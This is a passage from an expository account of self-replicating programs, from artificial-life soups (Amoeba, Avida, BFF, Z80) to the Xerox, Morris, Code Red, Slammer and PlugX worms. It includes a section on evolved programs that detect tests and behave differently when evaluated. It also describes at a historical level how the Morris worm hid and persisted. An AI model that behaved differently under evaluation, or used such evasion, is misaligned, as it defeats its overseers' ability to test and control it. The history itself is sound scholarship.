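Once exploitation is possible, its effects depend on other features of the environment. Free mixing and a large speed advantage for short copies make collapse more likely. If replicators interact only with their neighbors, some can spread to areas that parasites haven't reached. Compartments limit parasites in another way, because parasites that harm their own group also reduce their own chances of being copied.

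Designers can also leave an opening for parasites without noticing. In one version of their system, Jha and colleagues disabled STEAL and charged each operation to the program whose memory it used, even if the other program's processor had run it. Programs evolved that moved into their partner's half of the memory and copied themselves from there, so the system charged the partner for the copying.

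## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Most of the programs described so far descended from a self-copying program that a person wrote, as everything in Tierra descended from the ancestor program that Ray wrote. Whether a self-copying program can appear without an author depends on how rare such programs are among random ones and whether anything besides luck helps to produce them.

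### Amoeba

In 1996 Andrew Pargellis, a scientist at Bell Laboratories, reported that self-copying programs had appeared spontaneously in Amoeba, a system modelled on Tierra. According to *Digital Organisms Emerge From Random Code Soup* (Braunberg, 1996), each run began with 40 random programs, each made of 1 to 25 operations drawn from a set of 16. Three of the 16 operations were essential for copying: one reserved memory for a child, one copied an operation into it, and one set up the child's registers so that it could run.

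In Amoeba, a program of only five operations could copy itself, and about one random program in 10,000 did. Amoeba started with a batch of 40 random programs and, if none of them could copy itself, added another 40 after a while. At those odds, it would need about 250 batches on average to get a program that could.

Once a copier existed, its descendants filled the 1,000 places in memory. A reaper then killed about a third of the programs, and about 50 new random ones entered along with the copiers' offspring. The copiers first lost useless code and later gained extra copying instructions, which made it harder for newcomers to establish themselves. Parasites two or three operations long often surrounded the copiers.

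Pargellis had chosen the operations so that copiers would be common, but he later made the problem harder. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes a version with 32 instructions, designed so that a copier would need nine of them. Colonies appeared whose members had only seven of these. Neighbours in a colony shared their instruction pointers, so no member needed the code for keeping its own. Because a random program needed fewer specific instructions to be a copier, copiers were much more likely to arise by chance.

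Another version removed the protection that stopped programs from writing over one another and made programs find places in memory by matching patterns. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) reports that copiers still arose, although such changes had seemed likely to make a chance copier very improbable. In its account, the soup began to organise itself before anything in it could replicate, as some instructions became more common than others and short sequences then spread through memory. Sometimes these sequences combined into a copier.

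### The odds in Avida

Random search can find self-copying programs in Avida, though its designers had assumed it never would. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports a test of a billion random programs of length 15, of which 58 could copy themselves. With 26 instructions to choose from, there are about 1.7 × 10²¹ programs of that length. If only one of them could copy itself, a thousand processors that each tested a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it, but at the rate measured in the test they would find about 58 copiers every second.

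C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, replaced sampling with a complete search. They tested all of the roughly 209 billion programs of eight instructions and found 914 copiers, or one in 228 million. There were none of length seven, and an earlier search had found none of length five or six. They expressed the rarity of copiers as an amount of information:

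I = −log₂₆(914/26⁸) ≈ 5.9

The formula gives its result in instructions. The value of 5.9 for eight-instruction copiers means that they are about as rare as programs that need one exact instruction in each of 5.9 positions and can have any instruction in the rest. For the 58 copiers of length 15, the value is about 5.1. Copiers are therefore more common among the longer programs, at about one in 17 million, presumably because the instructions they need can go in more places.

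These odds depend heavily on the instruction set. All 914 copiers contained the same three instructions, which Avida's designers had supplied. These instructions allocate memory, copy an instruction and separate the offspring from its parent. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) points out that the standard instruction set has changed since 1993 and that how common copiers are depends on the set used. *From Entropy to Information* gives the extreme case, in which a single instruction could mean "replicate the entire sequence it is in" and copiers would be very easy to find.

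Luck also affected what could evolve later. The 914 copiers belonged to two families, which used different combinations of the remaining instructions. C G and colleagues evolved ten populations from each copier and rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic tasks. Nearly all the copiers became fitter, but only one family evolved the ability to perform any of the tasks. In 200 runs that each started with all 914 copiers in one population, the winners came disproportionately from a small region of the set.

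### A soup of self-modifying programs

*Computational Life*, a 2024 paper by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google, went further than Amoeba and Avida. Its main system had no instructions for reserving memory or releasing offspring, and no program received a score.

The system, BFF, uses a dialect of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language. Each program is a string of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing. The instructions move two heads along the string, raise or lower a byte by 1, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of a loop. The heads work on the same string that contains the code, so a program can rewrite itself while it runs. The simulator repeats three steps:

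1. It picks two programs at random and joins them into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string from the first byte until the code ends or reaches a limit on the number of steps.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup.

A program can copy itself with very little code. In one version of BFF, the copying instruction also moves the reading head forward by one byte. Suppose the reading head starts at byte 0, where the first program begins, and the writing head starts at byte 64, where its partner begins. In simplified form, a loop of four instructions can then copy the whole program. The first marks the start of the loop, the second copies a byte, the third moves the writing head forward, and the fourth returns to the start unless the reading head has reached a zero. After 64 rounds, the partner is a copy of the first program. Most of the other 60 bytes can have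 any value, though a zero would end the loop early and a stray instruction before the loop could move the heads.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected copiers by compressing the soup. Random bytes hardly compress, but a soup full of copies does, so the compressed size falls suddenly when copiers take over. In about 40% of runs, copiers took over within 16,000 rounds of pairing.

In the main runs, any two programs could meet. When the researchers placed the programs on a grid, copiers still took over but spread more slowly. Copiers also arose without background mutation, because programs created variation by overwriting parts of one another. The team also obtained copiers in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor from the 1970s.

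No self-copying programs arose in one language, SUBLEQ. Its single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the code if the result is zero or less. Copiers are possible in SUBLEQ, since the researchers wrote one by hand, but it was much longer than a BFF copier, which probably explains why none arose from random code. In the simulated world that Cotler and colleagues constructed, by contrast, replication of the kind they defined is impossible.

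### Whether interaction finds copiers or only spreads them

The compression test shows when copiers had filled the soup, but not when the first one appeared. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 paper, introduces a detector for individual copiers. The detector joins a program to 64 random bytes, runs the pair and takes whatever is now in the second half as the program for the next run. It does this five times in a row, in several separate lines, and compares the results. A program counts as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive in at least three lines. The copy need not be perfect, because many bytes have no function.

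Knierim and colleagues used this detector to test whether interaction between programs helps to find the first copier. The BFF soup went through an average of 5 million programs before a copier appeared, counting both members of a pair after every interaction. The researchers compared this with random processes in which programs never interacted. Some of these processes generated each new program from scratch, and others repeatedly changed a fraction of the bytes in existing programs. The researchers also varied how often each byte value occurred. The table gives the average number of programs tested per copier found, in millions.

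| How the random bytes were chosen | Whole program redrawn | 1 byte in 50 changed | 1 in 100 changed | 1 in 200 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 | 200 | 440 | 950 |
| In the proportions that BFF programs write | 1.7 | 10 | 19 | 35 |
| Half instructions, half other values | 0.45 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Half instructions or the value 64, half other values | 0.094 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.9 |

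Drawing uniformly random programs took about six times as many tries as running the soup. When half the bytes were instructions, random drawing was about 11 times faster than the soup. Adding the value 64 to the favoured half made it about 53 times faster, because that value makes it easier for the heads to start exactly one program apart. (The paper's own figure of 25 appears to compare programs in one process with interactions in the other.)

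Knierim and colleagues conclude that well-chosen random mutation finds copiers at least as easily as interaction does. In the soup they studied, an interaction changed between one byte in 100 and one in 50 before copiers took over. At those rates, mutation with all byte values equally likely needed 40 to 90 times as many programs as the soup did, and mutation in the proportions that BFF programs write was two to four times slower than the soup. Random mutation did better than the soup only with two mixtures that the researchers designed knowing which bytes were instructions and why 64 would help.

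Random mutation with one simple adjustment outperforms the soup, which undermines the idea that the soup is an especially powerful way of searching. But the soup had no such adjustment, and copiers still arose in it much faster than under unadjusted mutation at similar rates.

Knierim and colleagues also tested the idea that copiers are built up from smaller copied pieces. They defined a merger as the copying of neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, and according to an earlier claim, copiers stopped emerging when a limit kept mergers from becoming too deep or too wide. The researchers cancelled every interaction that broke such a limit and used their detector to watch for copiers. Copiers still appeared, only somewhat more slowly when the limit was as low as two, but the limit prevented them from taking over. Even when the researchers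 cancelled every interaction that involved copying, a copier appeared in 40% of runs within 50 million rounds.

This gives a simpler explanation of BFF. Luck can produce the first copier, though some copiers die out before they spread. Programs need to interact only after a copier appears, because it can spread only by overwriting other programs.

### Copying and arithmetic in the same 32 bytes

BFF programs had no task beyond interacting. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added one to see how it would affect copying. They filled a grid with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each and ran them as Z80 machine code. They divided the population into 32 regions, called niches, and assigned each a polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n.

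In each round, the simulator drew pairs of programs, usually neighbours, and tested the first program of each pair on its own. It put a number in one of the simulated processor's registers, ran the program and read the answer from another register. A program passed if it answered correctly for three different inputs. Programs that failed had a 30% chance of interacting with their partner. For a program that passed, the chance was

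p = 1 − C·k/512

Here k is the average number of steps the program used in the test, 512 is the maximum, and C, normally 0.3, sets the penalty for slowness. If the interaction went ahead, the simulator joined the two programs, ran them and separated them as in BFF. Unlike Avida, which speeds up programs that solve tasks, this system only gave them more opportunities to interact. A copy of another program would eventually overwrite any program that calculated perfectly but could not copy itself.

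The first copiers to spread used a method that the researchers called Load–Push. One instruction loads two bytes of the program into a register, and the next pushes them into the partner's memory. The method has no loop, so copying all 32 bytes takes a long chain of these instructions, which fills the whole program. Such a long copier probably came first because even one pair of instructions copies two bytes, so the chain could grow gradually.

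Later copiers relied on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Cicala and colleagues tested a version that needs only four bytes, 1E 20 ED B0 in the usual hexadecimal notation:

1. The bytes 1E 20 put the number 32 in the register that holds the destination. Position 32 is where the partner begins.
2. The bytes ED B0 are LDIR. It reads the byte at the source address, which the simulator has already set to 0, and writes it to position 32.
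3. LDIR moves both addresses forward by one and repeats. After 32 repetitions, the partner is an exact copy.
4. The copying continues until the steps run out, but the addresses wrap round the 64-byte memory, so it only writes the same bytes over themselves.

The remaining 28 bytes are free for other uses. One program that evolved to calculate n + 1 fitted everything into nine bytes. It copied those nine bytes to its partner, added 1 to the input, stored the answer and stopped.

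At first, programs that did no arithmetic spread despite the rewards for arithmetic. The number of solved tasks fell as Load–Push copiers took over, because they had no room for anything else, and rose again after LDIR copiers replaced them. The rewards sped up this replacement. LDIR copiers also replaced Load–Push copiers when there were no tasks, but more slowly, even though every selected pair then interacted.

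The change happened without rewards because LDIR copiers survive mutation better. In a program that uses the four-byte LDIR copier, seven out of eight mutations fall in bytes that copying doesn't need, whereas a Load–Push copier uses every byte. The researchers confirmed the difference by mutating each kind of copier and checking whether it still worked after one, four and eight rounds of mutation and copying. Similarly, in Avida, a robust genome can beat a faster but more fragile one.

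Cicala and colleagues also disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Programs then evolved a loop around LDD, which copies one byte at a time. These copiers took over much more slowly. They replaced Load–Push within the length of the experiment when programs were rewarded for tasks, but without tasks they had not finished replacing it after ten million rounds.

Copying took up space that programs could have used for calculation. In a control experiment, the simulator did the copying, so programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. They solved the quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50% to 60% when they had to copy themselves. They solved the cubic tasks in 21% to 31% of runs, compared with 4% to 7% when they had to copy themselves.

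### Programs that did not copy during the test

The penalty for slowness had a side effect that resembles what Ofria reported in Avida. During the test, a program had no real partner, and the simulator discarded anything it wrote to the other half of memory, so copying used up steps without producing offspring. Most programs saved steps by stopping as soon as they had an answer, but in a minority of runs, programs evolved that behaved differently in tests than in interactions.

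The test number was an integer from 0 to 15, so the register that held it was nonzero for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. In a real interaction, the simulator always set this register to zero. Some programs used the difference to stop early when the register was nonzero and continue otherwise. The proportion of programs that did so rose with the penalty, though the relationship was weak (rank correlation of 0.21 over 800 runs).

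One of the programs Cicala and colleagues published calculates n² and contains the bytes ED 4B ED B0. Read from the first byte, they form a single instruction that loads a number from memory into a register, with ED B0 as part of the address, so nothing is copied. The program then adds the register's value to a running total and checks whether the result is zero. In a test with a nonzero input, the result isn't zero, and the program goes on to calculate the square. In an interaction, the result is zero, and the program jumps back to the second byte. Read from there, the bytes mean "set the counter" and "copy the block", so the program copies itself.

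As in Ofria's case, an input number is enough to trigger the difference in behaviour. The selection pressure was milder here, since copying during the test only made a program less likely to interact afterwards. But the published code is firmer evidence that selection can produce a program that copies itself in normal use and not when tested, because Ofria's case rests on his recollection.

### What the experimenters supplied

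All these copiers arose in worlds that made copying easy. Soon after Amoeba was announced, Tyler (1996) objected in *Modelling of abiogenesis* that Pargellis had begun with meaningful instructions and supplied the machinery that strung them together and ran them. This is a fair criticism of Amoeba as a model of the origin of life, and it applies in part to the later systems.

The most important thing the designers supplied was the ability to copy data. Avida's copiers all used its replication instructions. BFF has an instruction that copies a byte, and the Z80 has one, LDIR, that copies a whole block. Disabling LDIR delayed the compact copiers in the Z80 experiment, but programs could still move data in other ways. No copier appeared in SUBLEQ, which has only subtraction.

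Starting conditions mattered too. The four-byte Z80 copier works because the simulator sets the source address to zero and places every partner 32 bytes away. With less convenient settings, the program would need more instructions, and each extra byte that required a specific value would make it 256 times rarer in random code.

The programs also received energy without doing anything to obtain it. In BFF and the Z80 experiment, the processor ran whatever bytes it found for up to a fixed number of steps, and this allowance was renewed at each interaction. The Z80 experiment penalized slowness only in the test, so copying during an interaction carried no penalty. Jha and colleagues' simulator deducted energy for each instruction but replenished it every round.

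Finally, the simulators kept bringing programs together and let them overwrite each other. An improbable event becomes likely after enough attempts, and the Z80 simulator paired programs for a million rounds. An ordinary computer's operating system normally prevents one program from writing into another's memory, and it doesn't keep running random bytes.

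## The Xerox and Morris worms

Self-copying programs are unlikely to arise by chance on ordinary computers, and people wrote all the early ones that spread across networks. One of the first was Creeper, which B. Thomas of Bolt Beranek and Newman built for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, recalled that Creeper would start to print a file, stop, move to another machine and continue running there. A later version sometimes copied itself instead of just moving. Another program, Reaper, then searched the network for copies of Creeper and logged them out.

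### Worms that shared work

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where a local network connected more than 100 Alto computers. Many of the machines stood idle at night, running a memory test, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as if they were one large computer. They had written up their first results by May 1980, in *Notes on the "Worm" programs*. They took the name "worm" from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program runs loose in a network.

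A Xerox worm consisted of copies of one program, called segments, on several machines. It grew and repaired itself as follows:

1. A segment sends a message to one machine after another to find out whether it is idle. The memory test replies that it is.
2. The segment requests that the idle machine restart and load its new program from the segment itself.
3. The new segment starts running and exchanges regular status reports with the others.
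4. If a segment's reports stop arriving, the others treat it as dead, and one of them looks for a replacement.

The Xerox worms depended on users' cooperation. A segment could not take over a machine that was running another program, and users could reclaim their computers by restarting them. To reassure users, Shoch and Hupp left out any code that could write to a local disk.

Some of the worms did useful work. One telephoned people with wake-up calls and kept its list of calls on several machines so that a single failure would not lose it. Another divided the work of drawing animations among machines, and a third tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines. The first worm the researchers built, the "existential worm", did nothing except stay in existence. Its segments shut themselves down at random intervals so that the researchers could test the procedure for replacing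 them.

The existential worm came closer to having a goal than the programs in Tierra did. Each segment stored the number of machines the worm was supposed to occupy, and a shortfall triggered a search for more. But its designers had supplied the number, and the program responded to a shortfall in the same way whatever the cause.

### The night a worm ran out of control

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to test its control mechanism. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon found the machine, loaded its program and crashed it again. Each crash left the worm one segment short, so it kept looking for another machine. Nobody could tell which machines still had working segments, and some machines were in locked rooms.

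The researchers speculated that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that its start-up code no longer worked, but they described no examination of a faulty copy. The explanation is plausible because a segment used its start-up code only once, on arrival, and normally sent out copies of the program it was running. If the start-up code was damaged after that, the segment could have kept running while every copy it sent out crashed.

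If that is what happened, the fault was a copying error, but it did not start a new variant because the faulty copies crashed before they could copy themselves. The damage spread because the surviving segments kept applying a sensible repair rule to a failure it could not fix.

Shoch and Hupp had worried about losing control of a worm, so they had built in an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a message over the network that stopped every segment. About 100 crashed Altos remained around the building, and someone had to restart each by hand because they could not respond to the network.

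Other worms grew too large for reasons the researchers understood better. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone disconnects the middle, each segment stops receiving reports from the other and finds a new partner. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms of two segments each. Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. They also wrote a "worm watcher" that could restrict or shut down a worm that exceeded set limits on its size. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

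### How the Morris worm spread and hid

The Morris worm had no emergency stop, and the owners of the machines it entered had not agreed to take part. Its author was Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell and the son of the Robert Morris who had played the game Darwin. He released it on 2 November 1988, when the Internet connected about 60,000 computers. It could run only on Sun 3 and VAX machines with versions of Berkeley Unix.

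Within weeks, programmers had reconstructed the worm's code from captured copies. The most detailed analyses are Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), and Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*. Eichin and Rochlis called the program a virus, but it is usually called a worm because it ran independently.

The Morris worm entered machines through flaws in two common network services, through guessed passwords, and through settings that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. It first sent a short program, which then fetched the rest of the worm from the sending machine. It found new targets by reading each infected machine's lists of other machines.

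Several features made the Morris worm hard to notice or study. It ran under the name of a Unix command interpreter, deleted its files after reading them into memory, and disguised the text inside its code. About every three minutes, it also copied itself into a new process and the old one exited. The new process continued from the same point, but with a new identification number and no record of the processor time already used. This made the worm harder to catch and, as Spafford noted, restored the priority that Unix gradually takes away from long-running processes. It did not always work, since he saw some copies that had accumulated more than 600 seconds of processor time.

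Restarting a machine removed the worm, because it kept no copy of itself on disk. But administrators often found restarted machines overloaded again within minutes, because infected machines nearby had sent new copies.

### The one-in-seven rule

Morris had included a check meant to limit the number of copies on each machine. Soon after a new copy started, it tried to contact any copy already listening on the same machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, and the result determined which would quit. Seeley's account differs from Eichin and Rochlis's on which result eliminated which copy, but in both accounts each copy had an even chance.

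One in seven new copies, chosen at random, skipped this check. These copies did not look for an existing copy or listen for later ones. Spafford called them "immortal" because no later arrival could eliminate them. He thought the rule was probably meant to stop defenders from running a fake copy that would make every real one quit.

The appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991) gives a simpler version of the rule, in which the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and, after every seventh "yes", copied itself anyway. The three analyses of the code agree on a different sequence. The new copy was already running on the machine when it reached the check, and it made the random draw before trying to contact another copy. An immortal copy therefore never detected whether the machine was already infected.

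### How copies piled up

The one-in-seven rule was only part of the problem. A copy that lost the draw did not quit until it had made considerable progress guessing passwords, and it could infect other machines in the meantime. The check also often failed. If several copies started on a clean machine at once, none would find a listener. All would then try to become the listener, one would succeed, and the rest would stop trying and become as hard to eliminate as the immortal copies. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers could take longer than the worm allowed, and the new copy would keep running as if it were alone.

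An invented example shows how these faults add up. Suppose that one new copy reaches a machine every minute for 70 minutes.

- If the check always works and losers quit at once, about 10 copies skip it and remain. The other 60 leave a single survivor, which makes 11 in total.
- If losers take 21 minutes to quit, the machine also holds those that lost in the last 21 minutes. There are about 18 of these (six-sevenths of 21), so the total is 29.
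- If half of the attempted checks also fail, another 30 copies remain permanently, but only about 9 losers are waiting to quit. The total is now 10 + 30 + 1 + 9 = 50.

Without any check there would be 70 copies. The one-in-seven rule alone accounts for 10 of the 50 in the last case, and slow exits and failed checks account for nearly all the rest. The real proportions are unknown, and the example assumes that copies arrive at a steady rate. In fact, more copies slowed the machine, which made more checks fail and let still more copies survive. Orman noted in *The Morris Worm* (2003) that the worm became less able to limit itself as infections increased.

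Copies of the worm arrived often because each new copy had no record of which machines its parent had already infected, and it could send copies straight back to the machine it came from. Heavily infected machines also attacked others faster. Each newly infected machine became another source of copies, and researchers later described this kind of growth with an equation for worms.

Seeley recorded the effect on the main computer science machine at the University of Utah, which the worm infected at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time. The machine's load, the average number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. It reached 5 after 32 minutes and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. An administrator killed the worms at 1:20 a.m., but new ones had pushed the load to 27 by 1:41. He shut the machine down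 eight minutes later. Even after that, the load climbed to 37 despite his continuous efforts to kill the worms.

### The outbreak and the cleanup

Mail logs at Cornell showed someone testing one of the worm's routes of entry from 19 October. They also showed a test or launch of the worm just before 5:02 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November, and the infection of a second Cornell machine at 5:04. The outbreak's starting point was less certain, because others traced it to a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that someone had logged into remotely from Cornell. The worm reached Stanford and the RAND Corporation in California by about 9 p.m., and the University of Maryland before 11.

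The first public warning went out at 2:28 a.m. on 3 November. About an hour later Andy Sudduth, at Harvard, posted an anonymous message on behalf of the worm's author, with an apology and three steps that would stop the worm from spreading. The message did almost no good, because one of the computers that should have relayed it was shut down during the crisis. According to Seeley, it took almost two days to get through.

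Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, posted the first fix just before 6 a.m. They closed the flaw in the mail service and advised administrators to rename the programs that Unix uses to build software, because the worm needed them to assemble itself on a new machine. That evening, programmers at Purdue University published a simpler way to stop the worm, and the Berkeley group released a repair for the other flawed service. By the afternoon of 4 November, teams at MIT and Berkeley had disassembled the whole program.

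Many sites had meanwhile disconnected from the network or turned off their mail. Disconnecting kept out the worm but also the instructions for removing it. Turning off only the mail was worse, because the worm could still get in by other routes. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that sites such as MIT and Berkeley worked well together partly because they had stayed connected. The emergency stop at Xerox had worked because every segment of the worm was programmed to respond to it, but with the Morris worm, administrators had to repair and clear their machines one site at a time.

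### How many machines were infected

The best-known estimate of how many machines the Morris worm infected, 6,000, began as a guess. On the evening of 3 November, two MIT officials told a television crew that there were about 60,000 computers on the Internet and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 machines had been infected. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked on the response at MIT, later wrote that the 10% "was a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that applying the 10% to the whole Internet gave a possible total of 6,000, but others reported that at least 6,000 machines had been hit.

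Later estimates are not much firmer. Fifteen years afterwards, Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000 infected machines, or 5% to 10% of the Internet, based on "some estimates". Seeley wrote only of hundreds or thousands. A message from Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus and gave a figure of about 2,500. If that many were infected, Stanford alone accounted for a large share of even the highest estimate.

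The Morris worm did not count its infections. It contained code that seemed intended to send a single byte to a machine at Berkeley from about one copy in 15, possibly to let someone track infections or to cast suspicion on Berkeley. Because of a programming mistake, the code never sent anything.

The cost is equally hard to total. The harm was lost computer time, interrupted mail and the work of removing the worm, which did not destroy data. According to the court's opinion, the estimated cost per site ranged from $200 to more than $53,000.

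### What Morris intended

The code gives mixed evidence about Morris's purpose. Assuming there was only one version, Spafford judged the worm benign in intent because it damaged no files and sent no information from infected machines except copies of itself. But Morris had taken trouble to hide it and to hinder analysis. Some features also suggest that the worm was unfinished. Eichin and Rochlis found that the distributed copies still contained meaningful names for parts of the program, including a routine called "cracksome", and took this as a sign of premature release. The short program that fetched the rest of the worm had room for 20 files but used only three, which led some people to suspect that Morris had planned a larger version.

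The appeal court accepted that Morris had wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. According to its opinion, he had meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, and had added the one-in-seven rule because he feared that administrators would program their machines to give a false "yes". He had underestimated how often copies would reach machines that were already infected. But the court held that prosecutors had to prove intent to access computers without authorisation, not intent to cause harm. It upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

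Morris's conviction therefore does not show that he meant to overload anyone's machine. The worm's check for existing copies is good evidence that he did not, since a programmer who wanted to overload machines would have had no reason to write it.

### Why the worm did not evolve

Before the first copy spread, Morris had already written the features that hid the worm and renewed its processes. The worm returned after administrators removed it because copies on other machines kept sending new ones. These behaviours can look like the product of selection because they all helped the worm persist, but selection did not produce them.

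The immortal copies came closer to natural selection, since they tended to accumulate on any one machine while other copies eliminated one another. However, they did not pass on their immortality to the copies they sent to other machines. Each of those copies made its own random draw when it started and had a one-in-seven chance of being immortal, whether or not its parent was. A copy inherited immortality only when it replaced its parent during the regular renewal, which did not increase the number of immortal copies. Immortal copies therefore lasted longer, but without heredity they could not become a larger share of each new generation.

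Errors in the code itself could in principle have been inherited. Each copy carried the worm's program files as data, sent them on and had the new machine turn one of them into a running program. Von Neumann's machine similarly uses its description twice, copying it and building from it. A VAX also passed on the Sun version, which it could not run, so an error there would not have affected the worm until it reached a Sun. But none of the three analyses reports an altered copy that continued to spread, and the brittleness of ordinary machine code makes one unlikely. The evidence is incomplete, since Spafford noted that nobody had systematically compared copies from different sites.

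Eichin and Rochlis thought that repeated infection was critical to the Morris worm's failure, because it overloaded machines, which drew attention to the worm and led people to respond. A version that copied itself less often might have lasted longer. Selection could have favoured slower copying in a population that varied and passed on its differences, but only a programmer could have made that change to the worm.

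The MIT team that reconstructed the Morris worm's source code decided not to publish it while many machines were still vulnerable, because someone could easily add a destructive line or two and release what Eichin and Rochlis called a "damaging mutated strain". By 8 December, Spafford knew of at least eleven reconstructed versions, and he thought keeping the code private could only delay its reuse.

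## Later worms, and whether worms evolve on their own

The Morris worm found new targets in lists stored on the machines it infected. Several later worms tried network addresses at random, which made their growth easy to describe with an equation.

### The growth equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied the equation to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, and let K be the number that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start of the outbreak. Later on, a fraction a of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only K(1 − a) new ones per hour. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

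da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

At first a is tiny and growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/K, or about 0.69/K. Growth in the number of infected machines is fastest when the worm has reached half of its targets, and then it slows. If T is the time at which it reaches half, the solution is

a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴷ⁽ᵗ⁻ᵀ⁾)

A successful variant spreading through a population of digital organisms follows the same S-shaped curve as a worm, but the variant replaces rival programs, whereas the worm only uses up uninfected machines. A worm can therefore spread very fast even if all its copies are identical and selection has nothing to act on.

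The equation assumes that every copy searches equally fast and that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to hourly counts of connection attempts at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. With a K of 1.8 per hour, the curve matched the counts reasonably well. Code Red switched itself off at midnight, as programmed, and became active again on 1 August. This time K was only about 0.7, although the code was the same. People had repaired more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime, so a random address was less likely to lead to a target. Like the fitness of Tierra's parasites, K depends on a program's surroundings as well as its code.

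### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software for which Microsoft had already released a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

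Moore and colleagues also estimated K at about 7 per minute and equated this with the doubling time of 8.5 seconds. According to the equation, that K gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds. The 8.5 seconds matches 1/K, the average time one infected machine needs to find one target. Their journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), omits the doubling time. Depending on which figure is used, the infected population doubled between seven and ten times a minute.

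Slammer was fast because it was small and did not wait for replies. Its 376 bytes of code fit in a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data, so every attempt to find a target also delivered a complete copy of the worm. Code Red, at about 4,000 bytes, first had to open a connection and spent most of its time waiting for replies. Early in Slammer's spread, an infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 packets a second, and the fastest one observed sent 26,000.

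The worm's own traffic soon slowed its spread. If it had continued to double every 8.5 seconds until targets became scarce, the equation predicts that it would have spread from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in under three minutes. The measured curve followed the equation closely at first, then abruptly flattened because many networks had no capacity left and some had failed. After three minutes, the infected machines were sending a total of about 55 million packets a second. If 75,000 infected machines had each sent packets at the early rate, the total would have been 300 million a second.

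Slammer's copies were therefore competing for network capacity, much as programs in Tierra compete for memory. This competition did not favour any variant, because the copies all carried the same code. They did try different addresses. Mistakes in the worm's random-number code confined each copy to a limited cycle of addresses, and some cycles were longer than others. But each new copy set its starting point from how long its own machine had been running, so it did not inherit its parent's cycle. As with the Morris worm's "immortal" copies, the differences could affect a copy's success but were not inherited.

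Slammer carried no code for destroying or stealing data, yet its traffic contributed to cancelled flights and disabled cash machines. Within an hour, many sites were blocking its packets. This relieved the networks but barely limited infections, because the worm had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine. Nobody has identified its author or the first machine it infected.

### Worms that outlast their operators

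A worm can survive without its author's continued attention. Code Red should have been inactive between its shutdown in July and its return on 1 August, but it stayed active on some infected machines whose clocks were set to the wrong date, and it could spread again when the date allowed. Code Red II, a later and unrelated worm, stopped on 1 October as its author had intended. The original Code Red came back every month and, when Staniford and colleagues wrote, had grown stronger each time for reasons they could not explain.

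PlugX is a clearer case, because its operators seem to have abandoned the server that controlled it. PlugX dates from 2008 and originally gave hackers remote control of a computer. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda released a version that spreads through USB flash drives, probably to take files from computers with no internet connection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* cites court documents alleging that the Chinese government paid the group to develop this version.

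When someone opens an infected drive, the worm displays the person's files as usual and copies itself to the computer. It then checks every 30 seconds for other drives to infect. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that the worm spread out of control this way and that its operators probably abandoned the server because it could no longer manage thousands of infected computers.

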